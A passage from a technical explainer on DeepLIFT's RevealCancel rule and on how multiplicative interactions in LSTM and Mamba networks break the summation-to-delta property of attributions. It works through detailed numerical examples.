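$$m_{\Delta x^+ \Delta y^+} = \frac{\Delta y^+}{\Delta x^+}, \qquad m_{\Delta x^- \Delta y^-} = \frac{\Delta y^-}{\Delta x^-}.$$

The first bracket in $\Delta y^+$ is the effect of adding the positive part to the reference. The second is the effect of adding it after the negative part. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which presents one of the packages that offer the rule, describes the positive multiplier as the average of these two effects, divided by $\Delta x^+$. The average is a Shapley value for a game with two players, the positive part and the negative part, which can be added in only two orders.

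Adding the two formulas cancels $f(x^0 + \Delta x^+)$ and $f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)$, since each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. This leaves $f(x) - f(x^0) = \Delta y$, so RevealCancel satisfies summation-to-delta for any $f$, and the total stays correct when the multipliers are chained. If all the inputs change $x$ in the same direction, either $\Delta x^+$ or $\Delta x^-$ is zero and the rule gives the same multiplier as Rescale.

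In the network for the minimum, the positive part of the ReLU's input is 5, the negative part is −3 and the reference is 0. The formulas give

$$\Delta h_2^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}(5 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0) = 3.5, \qquad \Delta h_2^- = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 5) = -1.5.$$

The multipliers are 0.7 for the positive part and 0.5 for the negative part. The output subtracts $h_2$, so $i_1$ contributes $5 - 3.5 = 1.5$ and $i_2$ contributes $0 + 1.5 = 1.5$. If the input values are swapped, the ReLU's output stays at its reference value, but its positive and negative parts are 1.5 and −1.5, so each input again contributes 1.5. Each input therefore gets half the minimum, whichever one is smaller.

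Here RevealCancel matches the Shapley value exactly because there is only one input of each sign. When several inputs share a sign, it computes a Shapley value for the group and divides it among them in proportion to their weighted changes. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* calls this a 2-partition approximation and the Rescale rule a 1-partition approximation, since Rescale puts all inputs into one group.

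The proportional division can be wrong. Suppose the function is $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 3)$, with both inputs at 0 in the reference run and $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ in the actual run. The output is 1, and neither input alone would have raised it above 0, so the Shapley value gives each input 0.5. Because both inputs are positive, RevealCancel gives the same result as Rescale, 0.25 to $x_1$ and 0.75 to $x_2$. More groups would reduce such errors, but every combination of groups requires an evaluation of $f$, so each added group doubles the number of evaluations from the four that RevealCancel needs.

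These local errors and the chain rule both bias DeepLIFT's estimates of Shapley values. Some later methods reduce this bias in other ways. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* reports that Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, which passes uncertainty through the layers, had lower bias than DeepLIFT in an empirical study. Another method, Shapley Explanation Networks, requires an architecture in which each hidden node has only a few inputs, typically two to four.

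### Cancellations that stay hidden

Some cancellations would stay hidden even with a better approximation of the Shapley value. *CAFE* (2023), which proposes a method for features with conflicting effects, tested several attribution methods on a small network for XNOR, a function that returns 1 if two binary inputs agree and 0 if they differ. RevealCancel gave both features a score of zero, as did the Rescale rule, integrated gradients and the other methods in the comparison.

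With a single score per feature, both inputs must get zero. When they go from 0 to 1, the output is 1 before and after, so their contributions must sum to zero, and the two inputs play identical roles. The Shapley value is also zero for each, because whichever input changes first lowers the output by 1 and the second raises it by 1. *CAFE* keeps positive and negative effects separate all the way to the features and reports +1 and −1 for each. RevealCancel separates them at each nonlinearity but adds them together in the final score.

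On a second small network, which used GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the two DeepLIFT rules attributed the rise in output to different features. The Rescale rule gave −5.66 to the first feature and 5.77 to the second, the same as integrated gradients. RevealCancel gave 24.56 and −24.44. Both pairs have nearly the same small total, so summation-to-delta gives no basis for choosing between them.

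### Tests on digits and simulated DNA

The evidence that RevealCancel helps in trained networks comes mainly from two experiments in the 2017 paper. In the first, Shrikumar and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before the softmax. It classified 99.2 percent of the test images correctly. They tested the attributions by erasing pixels to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6.

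For each pixel, the team subtracted the score for the target digit from the score for the original digit, then erased up to 157 pixels (20 percent of the image) with the largest positive differences. If the original digit is an 8 and the target is a 3, a good attribution method should find the strokes that make the image an 8 rather than a 3, and erasing them should shift the network's log-odds strongly toward the 3. The team measured this shift on 1,000 test images of the original digit.

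DeepLIFT with RevealCancel produced larger shifts than the other backpropagation-based methods. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, did poorly, perhaps because it loses the evidence against a digit. Using 10 steps instead of 5 for integrated gradients made little difference. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale on various layers made DeepLIFT's results worse, which suggests that RevealCancel's advantage comes from treating positive and negative contributions separately. Saturation and thresholding are unlikely to explain the advantage, because they seem to be rare on MNIST. The test is narrow because it can only remove ink, so it can turn an 8 into a 3 but not a 3 into an 8.

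In 2018, Shrikumar and colleagues tested how well contributions predict the effect of resetting hidden neurons in the same digit classifier, and RevealCancel also did better here. In the second convolutional layer, using RevealCancel on the fully connected layers instead of Rescale throughout reduced the mean absolute error from 255.1 to 145.7. In the first layer, the error fell only from 454.4 to 422.2. RevealCancel added less than two seconds to the running time.

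The second experiment in the 2017 paper was the simulated DNA task, in which the researchers knew where they had put the motifs. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the motifs for the proteins GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. One network learned to predict whether each sequence contained both motifs, whether it contained GATA1, and whether it contained TAL1.

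For each motif, the team took the five best matches in every test sequence and added up the importance each method assigned within each match. TAL1 matches should score high on the TAL1 task and low on the GATA1 task, and stronger matches should score higher. On the task that requires both motifs, each motif should score high, and higher still when its partner is present. This task resembles taking the minimum of two inputs, since one motif adds little without the other.

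On that question, the Rescale rule gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less in some sequences with both motifs, as did gradient × input and integrated gradients. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected these misses. Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input had no such misses, but it gave TAL1 positive importance for the GATA1 question and did not score the motifs higher when both were present.

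Unlike on MNIST, using RevealCancel on every layer did not work best. The attributions were less noisy with the Rescale rule on the two convolutional layers and RevealCancel only on the fully connected layer. The DeepLIFT paper attributes this to the way convolutional neurons detect motifs. Such a neuron scans every position in the sequence, and most positions resemble its motif only by chance. At these positions, some letters raise the neuron's weighted sum and others lower it, and the total stays below the threshold at which the neuron becomes active.

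Suppose a detector computes $f(x) = \max(0,\ x - 2)$ with a reference of $x = 0$, and the letters at one position raise $x$ by 3 and lower it by 2. The output is 0 in both runs, so the Rescale multiplier is 0 and no letter gets any credit from this neuron. RevealCancel also considers what would have happened without the negative part. The positive part alone would have produced an output of 1, so the rule assigns

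$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) = 0.5, \qquad \Delta y^- = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 1) = -0.5.$$

The positive and negative parts sum to zero, but the letters that produce them can still get nonzero scores. Across many positions and detectors, this produces small positive and negative scores throughout the background.

The same calculation gives the second input in the minimum a nonzero contribution when $i_1 = 3$ and $i_2 = 5$. The ReLU's output is again 0 in both runs, and RevealCancel assigns 1.5 and −1.5. The formulas cannot distinguish an informative cancellation from a chance one, so the user must judge which is more likely in each layer. Version 0.6.6 of the DeepLIFT software adopted the combination from the DNA experiment as its default, with Rescale on convolutional layers and RevealCancel on fully connected ones.

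Both experiments from 2017 support RevealCancel on similar tasks more than they support a general ranking of the rules. The DNA results in particular depend on the paper's own list of desirable properties, and knowing where a motif was inserted does not show how much the network relied on it.

### How the two rules share interactions

Attribution methods can be compared mathematically, without choosing a test task. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) expands a function around the reference as a Taylor series, a sum of terms made of powers of the inputs' differences from their reference values. A term with only one input is an independent effect of that input. A term with several, such as $\Delta x_1^2\,\Delta x_2$, is an interaction, which is zero if any of its inputs returns to its reference value. Attribution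 methods differ in how they divide the interactions among the inputs.

For a single weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity, the Rescale rule divides each interaction term among its inputs in proportion to their exponents. For example, $x_1$ receives two thirds of a term in $\Delta x_1^2\,\Delta x_2$, and $x_2$ receives one third. RevealCancel does the same when all the inputs in the term push the sum in the same direction. When they push in opposite directions, RevealCancel first gives half of the term to the positive group and half to the negative group, then divides each half within its group in proportion to the exponents.

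A cubic function illustrates the difference. Let $y = u^3$, where $u$ is 0 in the reference run, and let $p$ be the positive part of its change and $n$ the negative part. Then

$$(p + n)^3 = p^3 + 3p^2 n + 3p n^2 + n^3.$$

The two middle terms, $3p^2n$ and $3pn^2$, are the interactions. The Rescale multiplier is $(p+n)^2$, so the positive part gets $p(p+n)^2 = p^3 + 2p^2n + pn^2$, which contains two thirds of the first interaction and one third of the second. Under RevealCancel it gets $p^3 + 1.5\,p^2n + 1.5\,pn^2$, which contains half of each. With $p = 2$ and $n = -1$, the output rises by 1. The Rescale rule assigns 2 to the positive part and −1 to the negative part, while RevealCancel assigns 5 and −4. For $y = u^2$ the only interaction is $2pn$, where both exponents are 1, so the two rules agree.

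With more inputs, RevealCancel's equal split between the groups can move a large share to one input. In the term $\Delta x_1^2\,\Delta x_2\,\Delta x_3^2$, the Rescale rule gives $x_1$ and $x_3$ two fifths each and $x_2$ one fifth. If only $x_3$ lowers the sum, RevealCancel gives one half to $x_3$, one third to $x_1$ and one sixth to $x_2$. The Shapley value gives one third to each.

Deng and colleagues judged fourteen methods by three principles. A method should cover nearly all the terms of the Taylor series, assign each term only to the inputs that appear in it, and distribute each term completely. Both DeepLIFT rules satisfy all three, so the principles do not favor either one, and they caution that satisfying the principles does not make an attribution ideal. The analysis applies only indirectly to ReLU networks because a ReLU has no Taylor series at its kink, so they replace it with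 softplus, a smooth approximation. Their results for DeepLIFT describe one layer at a time, and their numerical checks did not include the methods that pass scores back from layer to layer.

### Sums inside a nonlinearity and products

RevealCancel applies where a network adds its inputs together and passes the sum through one nonlinearity. Its formulas require a single number $x$, whose change divides into a positive and a negative part, and a function $f$ of $x$ alone. An LSTM gate computes its value this way, by applying a sigmoid to a weighted sum, so RevealCancel can divide the change in that value among the gate's inputs. The formulas do not cover the next step, which multiplies the gate's value by another quantity that can also change.

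The LSTM then multiplies the gate's value by another varying signal. RevealCancel, like the Linear and Rescale rules, provides no multipliers for such a product. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) list how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks as an open question.

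## Why a product breaks the sum

The Linear rule works because a weight has the same value in the reference run and the actual run. Many networks also multiply two values that both depend on the input. LSTM gates do this at every step of a sequence, and attention layers do it too. Both factors can differ from their reference values, so neither can serve as a fixed weight for the other.

### The interaction term

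Suppose a neuron computes $y = ab$. Writing $a$ as $a^0 + \Delta a$ and $b$ as $b^0 + \Delta b$, multiplying out and subtracting the reference value $a^0 b^0$ gives

$$\Delta(ab) = b^0\,\Delta a + a^0\,\Delta b + \Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

Shrikumar and colleagues derived this expansion in their 2016 preprint. The first term is the change $a$ would have caused alone, with $b$ at its reference value, and the second is the change $b$ would have caused alone. The third is the interaction term, which exists only because both factors changed.

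The product $ab$ is the area of a rectangle with sides $a$ and $b$. When $a$ grows from 2 to 5 and $b$ grows from 3 to 4, the area grows from 6 to 20. Of the 14 added units, 9 are in the strip added by extending $a$, 2 are in the strip added by extending $b$, and 3 are in the corner between the strips. The corner is the interaction term, and summation-to-delta requires the contributions to include it exactly once.

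The derivative of $ab$ is $b$ with respect to $a$, and $a$ with respect to $b$. The ordinary-gradient treatment uses these derivatives, taken at the actual input, as the multipliers. The contributions then add up to

$$b\,\Delta a + a\,\Delta b = \Delta(ab) + \Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

Since $b = b^0 + \Delta b$, the contribution $b\,\Delta a$ includes the whole interaction term $\Delta a\,\Delta b$, and so does $a\,\Delta b$. In the rectangle, the contributions are 12 and 5, which add up to 17, 3 too many. Taking the gradient at the reference instead gives $b^0\Delta a + a^0\Delta b$, or 11, which omits the interaction term. The correct total, 14, is halfway between the two, and the product rule in the 2016 preprint uses this midpoint.

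The product rule of calculus can ignore the corner because it deals with infinitesimal changes. Halving both changes halves the strips but reduces the corner to a quarter, so the error is easy to miss in a test that uses an input close to the reference. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, adapted DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image-recognition network with many products. They tested that the contributions added up, and that the multipliers approached the ordinary gradient as the input approached the reference. When they deliberately inserted a wrong derivative for inputs that had not changed, their program passed the first test and failed the second. Using the ordinary gradient for a product would fail the first test and pass the second.

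### When the error vanishes and when it is negative

The error at a product is $\Delta a\,\Delta b$, so it is zero whenever either factor has its reference value. That factor then acts as a fixed weight, and the ordinary gradient agrees with the Linear rule. If both factors rise or both fall, the error is positive and the contributions add up to more than the change in the product. If one rises and the other falls, the error is negative.

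Layer normalization, a common operation that divides a layer's activations by their spread, tends to produce negative errors. In effect, it multiplies each activation by a scale factor that shrinks as the activations spread out. Suppose an activation rises from 1 to 2 while the scale factor falls from 1 to 0.5. The product is 1 in both runs, so the contributions should sum to 0. The ordinary-gradient treatment assigns $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ to the activation and $2 \times (-0.5) = -1$ to the scale factor, for a total of −0.5.

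### Zero references and more factors

If both reference values are zero, the two single-factor terms are zero and the interaction term is the whole output. The ordinary gradient then assigns $ab$ to each factor, so the contributions sum to twice the output. If the gradient is taken at the reference instead, both contributions are zero.

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this result for Mamba, a sequence model that multiplies the main signal in each block by a gate computed from the same input. They analyzed gradient × input, which implicitly uses a reference of zero. When both factors are linear in the input, the scores of a gate's inputs add up to twice the score of its output, which they call "a spurious doubling of relevance". If the output of one such gate fed both factors of another, the total would double again, so three gates in a row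 would multiply it by eight. Real networks also have connections that bypass the gates, so the growth is less regular.

For a product of $k$ separate factors with zero references, the total contribution is $k$ times too large. The derivative with respect to each factor is the product of the others, so multiplying it by the factor's value assigns the entire output to that factor.

When the references are not zero, the size of the error depends on how many factors changed together. For three factors, the expansion has seven terms:

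$$\Delta(abc) = \Delta a\,b^0c^0 + a^0\,\Delta b\,c^0 + a^0b^0\,\Delta c + a^0\,\Delta b\,\Delta c + \Delta a\,b^0\,\Delta c + \Delta a\,\Delta b\,c^0 + \Delta a\,\Delta b\,\Delta c.$$

Kakati and Puhan use this expansion because VMamba multiplies three input-dependent quantities each time it adds new information to its memory. Under the ordinary-gradient treatment, the contribution of $a$ is $bc\,\Delta a$, which includes every term containing $\Delta a$. The same holds for $b$ and $c$, so adding the three contributions counts each single-factor term once, each two-factor interaction twice and the three-factor interaction three times.

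On trained networks, gradient × input can differ greatly from the output. Kakati and Puhan found median differences of 82 and 86 percent from the output logit for two sizes of VMamba. Products account for only part of this gap, because biases and the curvature of one-input nonlinearities also contribute to it.

### A counterexample with two inputs

Ancona and colleagues used a small function to show that DeepLIFT, as they formulated it, can violate summation-to-delta:

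$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

Let $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, with a reference of zero for both, and let the two factors be $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. Both factors are 0 in the reference run and 2 in the actual run, so the output $ab$ rises from 0 to 4.

The backward pass starts at the product, where the ordinary gradient sets the multiplier of $a$ to $b = 2$ and the multiplier of $b$ to $a = 2$. The Rescale rule then gives the multipliers for the ReLUs. The first ReLU's input goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The second ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. Multiplying along each path gives $x_1$ a multiplier of $2 \times 2/3 = 4/3$ and $x_2$ a multiplier of $2 \times 1 = 2$.

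| Quantity | Reference | Actual | Difference | Multiplier to $h$ | Contribution to $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $a$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $b$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $h$ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The two inputs receive 4 each, for a total of 8. The contributions of the two factors already add up to 8, and propagating them back through the ReLUs doesn't change the total. Gradient × input is further off, giving 6 to $x_1$ and 4 to $x_2$, for a total of 10. The Rescale rule removes the excess of 2 caused by the threshold in the first ReLU, but the excess of 4 caused by the product remains.

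Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the reference to the input, where $x_1 = 3\alpha$ and $x_2 = 2\alpha$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Until $\alpha$ reaches 1/3, the first ReLU is off and both derivatives are zero. After that, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $b = 2\alpha$, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $a = 3\alpha - 1$. The attributions are

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 3\int_{1/3}^{1} 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 3 \times \frac{8}{9} = \frac{8}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 2\int_{1/3}^{1} (3\alpha - 1)\,d\alpha = 2 \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{4}{3}.$$

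The integrated gradients contributions add up to 4, as they should. Integrated gradients avoids the double count because it evaluates each derivative while the other factor is still growing, whereas the ordinary-gradient treatment uses the other factor's final value throughout. The first input gets the larger share because its factor starts to rise only when the other factor has reached 2/3. Halving both of DeepLIFT's contributions would also give a total of 4, but would split it equally.

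### Where the fault lies

In the counterexample, the backward pass includes each connection exactly once, and the input contributions sum to the change in output for the weighted sum and both ReLUs. Only the multiplication breaks this rule, because its input contributions sum to 8 while its output changes by 4.

The 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues gave no rule for products, so it is not the source of the multipliers that cause this failure. Ancona and colleagues needed a multiplier for every operation to run DeepLIFT on existing networks. For operations with several inputs, they kept the original gradient, as they report the public DeepLIFT code did in September 2017. Equal reference values remove the error for pooling, their example of such an operation, but not for a product.

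The counterexample therefore shows a defect in one way of extending DeepLIFT to products. The 2016 preprint had already shown that the definition of the multiplier and the chain rule both allow a product rule that satisfies summation-to-delta. In the documentation of the original software, Kundaje Lab warns that using standard gradients at elementwise operations will probably violate this property, and recommends a program with a rule that satisfies it for networks containing such operations.

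Whether the problem arises can depend on how a program represents a function. The SiLU, a nonlinearity common in recent networks, multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, so $y = x\,\sigma(x)$. When $x$ rises from 0 to 2, the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to about 0.88 and the output rises from 0 to 1.76. Kakati and Puhan treat the SiLU as a single one-input function, so the Rescale rule assigns 1.76 to $x$. A program that treats it as a sigmoid followed by a multiplication, and uses the ordinary gradient for the multiplication, assigns 1.76 to $x$ as a direct factor and another 0.76 through the sigmoid. The total is then 2.52, although the output still rises by only 1.76.

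Gradient × input can give a SiLU's effect the wrong sign. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues showed that the method's score for $x$ exceeds the output by $x^2\sigma'(x)$, which is never negative. At $x = -2$, the output is −0.24 but the score is 0.18.

### The error in a whole network

None of these papers gives a formula for the total error that the ordinary-gradient treatment causes in a whole network, but we can derive one here with a single substitution into the general formula for incomplete operations. For each operation, that formula subtracts from $\Delta z$ the part $r$ of the operation's change that its inputs' contributions leave out, multiplied by the operation's multiplier to the target $z$.

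For a product $p$ with factors $a_p$ and $b_p$, the ordinary gradient gives

$$r_p = \Delta p - (b_p\,\Delta a_p + a_p\,\Delta b_p) = -\Delta a_p\,\Delta b_p.$$

Each product therefore adds its interaction term, multiplied by its own multiplier to the target. If every other operation is complete, the contributions of the input features add up to

$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta z} = \Delta z + \sum_p m_{\Delta p\,\Delta z}\,\Delta a_p\,\Delta b_p.$$

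The formula is exact for changes of any size. Its multipliers are the ones the program computes, including the ordinary gradients at any products between $p$ and the target. A product of more than two factors counts as a chain of two-factor products. The counterexample has one product, with a multiplier of 1 and an interaction term of $2 \times 2 = 4$, so the total is $4 + 4 = 8$.

For $z = abc$, with references of zero and each factor equal to 2, the output is 8. Computing $ab$ first gives two products, and each makes the contributions sum to more than the output. The inner product, $ab$, has an interaction term of 4 and a multiplier of $c = 2$, so it adds an excess of 8. The outer product, $ab$ times $c$, has an interaction term of $4 \times 2 = 8$ and adds another 8. The contributions therefore sum to $8 + 8 + 8 = 24$, three times the output, which matches the rule for $k$ factors.

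LRP's totals can also differ from the output, but that gap comes from biases and other constants. Kakati and Puhan write it as a sum over layers of the amounts these constants absorb. DeepLIFT avoids this gap because it explains the difference between two runs, where constants cancel. Interaction terms remain because they consist of differences.

Rescaling the contributions to the correct total does not generally fix them. For example, suppose $z = ab + c$, with references of zero, $a = b = 2$ and $c = 3$, so the output is 7. The ordinary-gradient treatment assigns 4 to $a$, 4 to $b$ and 3 to $c$, for a total of 11. Dividing the product's 4 equally between $a$ and $b$ would instead give 2, 2 and 3, making $c$ the most important input rather than the least. Multiplying the original scores by 7/11 corrects the total but still ranks $c$ last, because it shrinks every contribution by the same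 factor, while the error inflates only those that pass through the product.

Such distortions matter for the movie-review LSTM where Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients diverged. They measured how well summed attributions correlated with the change in the output. Doubling every attribution would not change the correlation, so the two methods must differ in the relative scores they give the words. The test does not separate the effect of the products from that of DeepLIFT's other approximations, but Ancona and colleagues blame the multiplicative interactions and advise against using their formulation of DeepLIFT on such networks.

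## What happens inside an LSTM cell

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries information from each step to the next. Early versions learned poorly over long sequences because the training signal is multiplied by some factor at each step as it travels back, so over many steps it grows very large or shrinks toward zero. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) addressed this with a memory cell that passes its content to the next step with a fixed weight of 1. This network, the LSTM, could link events more than 1,000 steps apart.

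An LSTM cell needs to control what enters and leaves its memory. A single fixed weight can't admit some inputs and keep out others, so Hochreiter and Schmidhuber multiplied the incoming signal by an input gate, a value between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. An output gate does the same for the outgoing signal. *Learning to Forget* (Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins, 2000) added a forget gate, which multiplies the old memory and so allows the cell to clear it. The LSTM with forget gates easily solved continual versions of several test problems on which the original LSTM had failed.

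### Three products per time step

At step $t$ the cell receives an input $x_t$, such as the vector that represents a word, and the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, which is its own output from the previous step. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, write the standard cell as six equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
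o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $W$ and $V$ are weights, $b$ is a bias, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. Both $c_0$ and $h_0$ are zero. The first three lines compute the forget, input and output gates. The fourth computes the candidate $g_t$, new content between −1 and 1 that the cell may store. The cell state $c_t$ is the memory. The forget gate sets how much of the old content stays, and the input gate sets how much of the candidate enters. The output gate sets how much of the result the rest of the network receives.

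DeepLIFT has rules for everything in the first four lines, which contain only weighted sums and one-input nonlinearities. The last two lines contain three products.

| Product | Multiplier of the gate (ordinary gradient) | Multiplier of the gated signal (ordinary gradient) | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_t\, c_{t-1}$ | $c_{t-1}$ | $f_t$ | $\Delta f_t\,\Delta c_{t-1}$ |
| $i_t\, g_t$ | $g_t$ | $i_t$ | $\Delta i_t\,\Delta g_t$ |
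| $o_t \tanh(c_t)$ | $\tanh(c_t)$ | $o_t$ | $\Delta o_t\,\Delta \tanh(c_t)$ |

In all three products, both factors can depend on the input. The current word $x_t$ affects both the input gate and the candidate. The forget gate responds to the current word, while the memory it multiplies depends on earlier words. The current word also affects both factors of the third product, since it affects the output gate directly and $c_t$ through the candidate. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) treats as standard a version with extra "peephole" connections, which feed the cell state into the gates, so the forget gate depends directly on the memory it multiplies.

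Murdoch and colleagues see these products as the place where an LSTM combines words. In one of their examples, the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a restaurant review, the opening words reverse the meaning of the positive last word. Greff and colleagues compared the standard cell with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, and found the forget gate to be one of the two most critical components. Their result suggests that designers can't simply drop the gates to make attribution easier.

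The backward equations in that study show where the ordinary gradient enters. Backpropagation from the cell state to the input gate's weighted sum multiplies by $g_t$ and then by the slope of the sigmoid. A program that overrides only the nonlinearities replaces the slope with the Rescale multiplier but leaves $g_t$ unchanged. The other two products in the cell also keep their ordinary gradients.

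### One step in numbers

Suppose a cell has one unit, one input $x$ and no biases, and $x$ is 0 in the reference run and 1 in the actual run. If the weight of $x$ is 2.197 for the input and output gates and 1.099 for the candidate, both gates rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and the candidate rises from 0 to 0.8. The forget gate has no effect at this first step because it multiplies $c_0 = 0$.

In the reference run the cell state and the output are both 0. In the actual run,

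$$c = 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72, \qquad \tanh(c) \approx 0.617, \qquad h = 0.9 \times 0.617 \approx 0.555.$$

The contributions should therefore sum to 0.555. Under the ordinary-gradient treatment, the output gate has a multiplier of $\tanh(c) = 0.617$, and $\tanh(c)$ has a multiplier of 0.9. The Rescale rule gives the tanh a multiplier of $0.617/0.72 \approx 0.857$, so the multiplier from $c$ to $h$ is $0.9 \times 0.857 \approx 0.771$. The input gate's multiplier is 0.771 times $g = 0.8$, and the candidate's is 0.771 times $i = 0.9$.

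| Quantity | Reference | Actual | Difference | Multiplier to $h$ | Contribution to $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $o$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.617 | 0.247 |
| $i$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.617 | 0.247 |
| $g$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.694 | 0.555 |

The total is 1.049, almost twice the change in the output, which is 0.555. The formula for the total error gives the same figure. The input product has an interaction term of $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ and a multiplier of 0.771, so it adds 0.247. The output product has an interaction term of $0.4 \times 0.617 = 0.247$ and a multiplier of 1, so it also adds 0.247. The total is therefore $0.555 + 0.247 + 0.247 = 1.049$.

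The sigmoids and the tanh pass their contributions back to $x$ unchanged, so $x$ receives a total of 1.049. Since $x$ is the only input, its contribution should equal the entire change in the output, which is 0.555.

The three contributions follow a simple pattern. As long as the reference memory is zero, each factor $a$ receives the output times the factor's relative change:

$$C_a = h\,\frac{\Delta a}{a}.$$

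The candidate started from zero, so it receives the whole output. Each of the two gates started from 0.5 and receives another $0.4/0.9 = 4/9$ of the output. The contributions add up to $1 + 8/9 \approx 1.89$ times the output.

### Memory carried over several steps

The forget gate first has an effect at the second step. For now, we set the recurrent weights $V$ to zero and suppose that the second input raises the forget and output gates from 0.5 to 0.9 but leaves the candidate at 0, so it adds nothing to the cell state. The cell state is then $0.9 \times 0.72 = 0.648$, and the output is $0.9 \times \tanh(0.648) \approx 0.513$.

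The candidate from the first step receives the whole output, 0.513. The input gate from the first step and the forget and output gates from the second each receive 4/9 of that, or 0.228. These contributions total 1.198, or 2.33 times the output. The total has grown since the first step even though the output has fallen.

In the error formula, the forget product adds an interaction term of $0.4 \times 0.72 = 0.288$, with a multiplier of 0.792. The first step's interaction term is still 0.32, but its multiplier is now $0.792 \times 0.9 = 0.713$ because it passes through the forget gate. Each later step multiplies it by that step's forget gate. After ten steps, about 35 percent of an error remains with forget gates of 0.9, about a tenth of one percent with gates of 0.5, and all of it with gates of 1. Forget gates near 1, which preserve the training signal over long gaps, therefore also preserve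 errors in the attribution.

Each step also adds new errors. If the cell stores a value at step 1 and reads it out at step 10, with the same gate values throughout, the value passes through one input product, nine forget products and one output product. The contributions then sum to $1 + 11 \times 4/9 \approx 5.9$ times the output.

The errors so far have all been positive, but they turn negative when a gate closes, as the forget gate is meant to do. Suppose the forget gate falls from 0.5 to 0.1 at the second step, with everything else as before. The memory drops to 0.072 and the output to 0.065. The forget gate's relative change is now $-0.4/0.1 = -4$, so its contribution is −4 times the output, or −0.259. The candidate contributes 0.065 and the other two gates 0.029 each. The contributions sum to −0.137, although the output is above its reference value. Rescaling them to the correct total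 would reverse the sign of every contribution.

In a real LSTM the recurrent weights are not zero, so the hidden state from one step feeds all the gates and the candidate of the next. This gives contributions a second route back through time, and along it the errors multiply instead of adding up. In the one-step example, the factors behind $h$ received 1.89 times its value, so if a later step assigns some contribution to $h$, those factors receive 1.89 times that contribution. If the forget gate stayed shut and only the hidden state carried the signal, with the same values at every step, three steps would inflate the total by a factor of $1.89^3 \approx 6.7$. Trained LSTMs use both routes, and their gates open and close, so the size and even the sign of the total error depend on the input sequence.

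### What a zero input does to the gates

Without biases, a reference of all zeros leaves every gate half open, because the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. The reference output is still zero, because the candidate is $\tanh(0) = 0$ and nothing is added to the memory.

The gates are half open at the reference, which limits the double count. If the gates in the one-step example had reference values of 0, each of the three factors would receive the whole output, and the total would be 3 times the correct value instead of 1.89 times. Dividing the total by the number of factors would not correct the error here, since that works only if every factor has a reference value of 0.

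Biases move the gates away from 0.5. *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) found that adding a bias of 1 to the forget gate was enough to make the LSTM perform as well as a rival design. With that bias, a zero input gives a forget gate of 0.73. This also reduces the attribution error, because a forget gate that opens fully from 0.73 adds just over a quarter of the output to the total at every step, while one that opens from 0.5 adds half.

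A bias on the candidate also makes the cell state build up even when the input is zero. With a candidate bias of 0.1, input and forget gates of 0.5 and no recurrent weights, the reference cell state is 0.05 after the first step and climbs toward 0.1. The reference activations then differ from step to step, so the program has to run the whole reference sequence through the network and keep the values from each step.

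Ancona and colleagues give a reason for the common choice of zero as a baseline, which is that a network with no biases outputs zero for a zero input if all its nonlinearities pass through the origin. This argument does not cover LSTMs because the sigmoid does not pass through the origin, though an LSTM without biases still outputs zero for a zero input. For text, a vector of zeros also usually corresponds to no word. When Murdoch and colleagues applied integrated gradients to LSTMs, they chose a sequence of periods as the baseline, after what they describe as extended experimentation and an exchange with the method's creators. The reference values of the gates and memory are then those the periods produce.

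### The movie-review test

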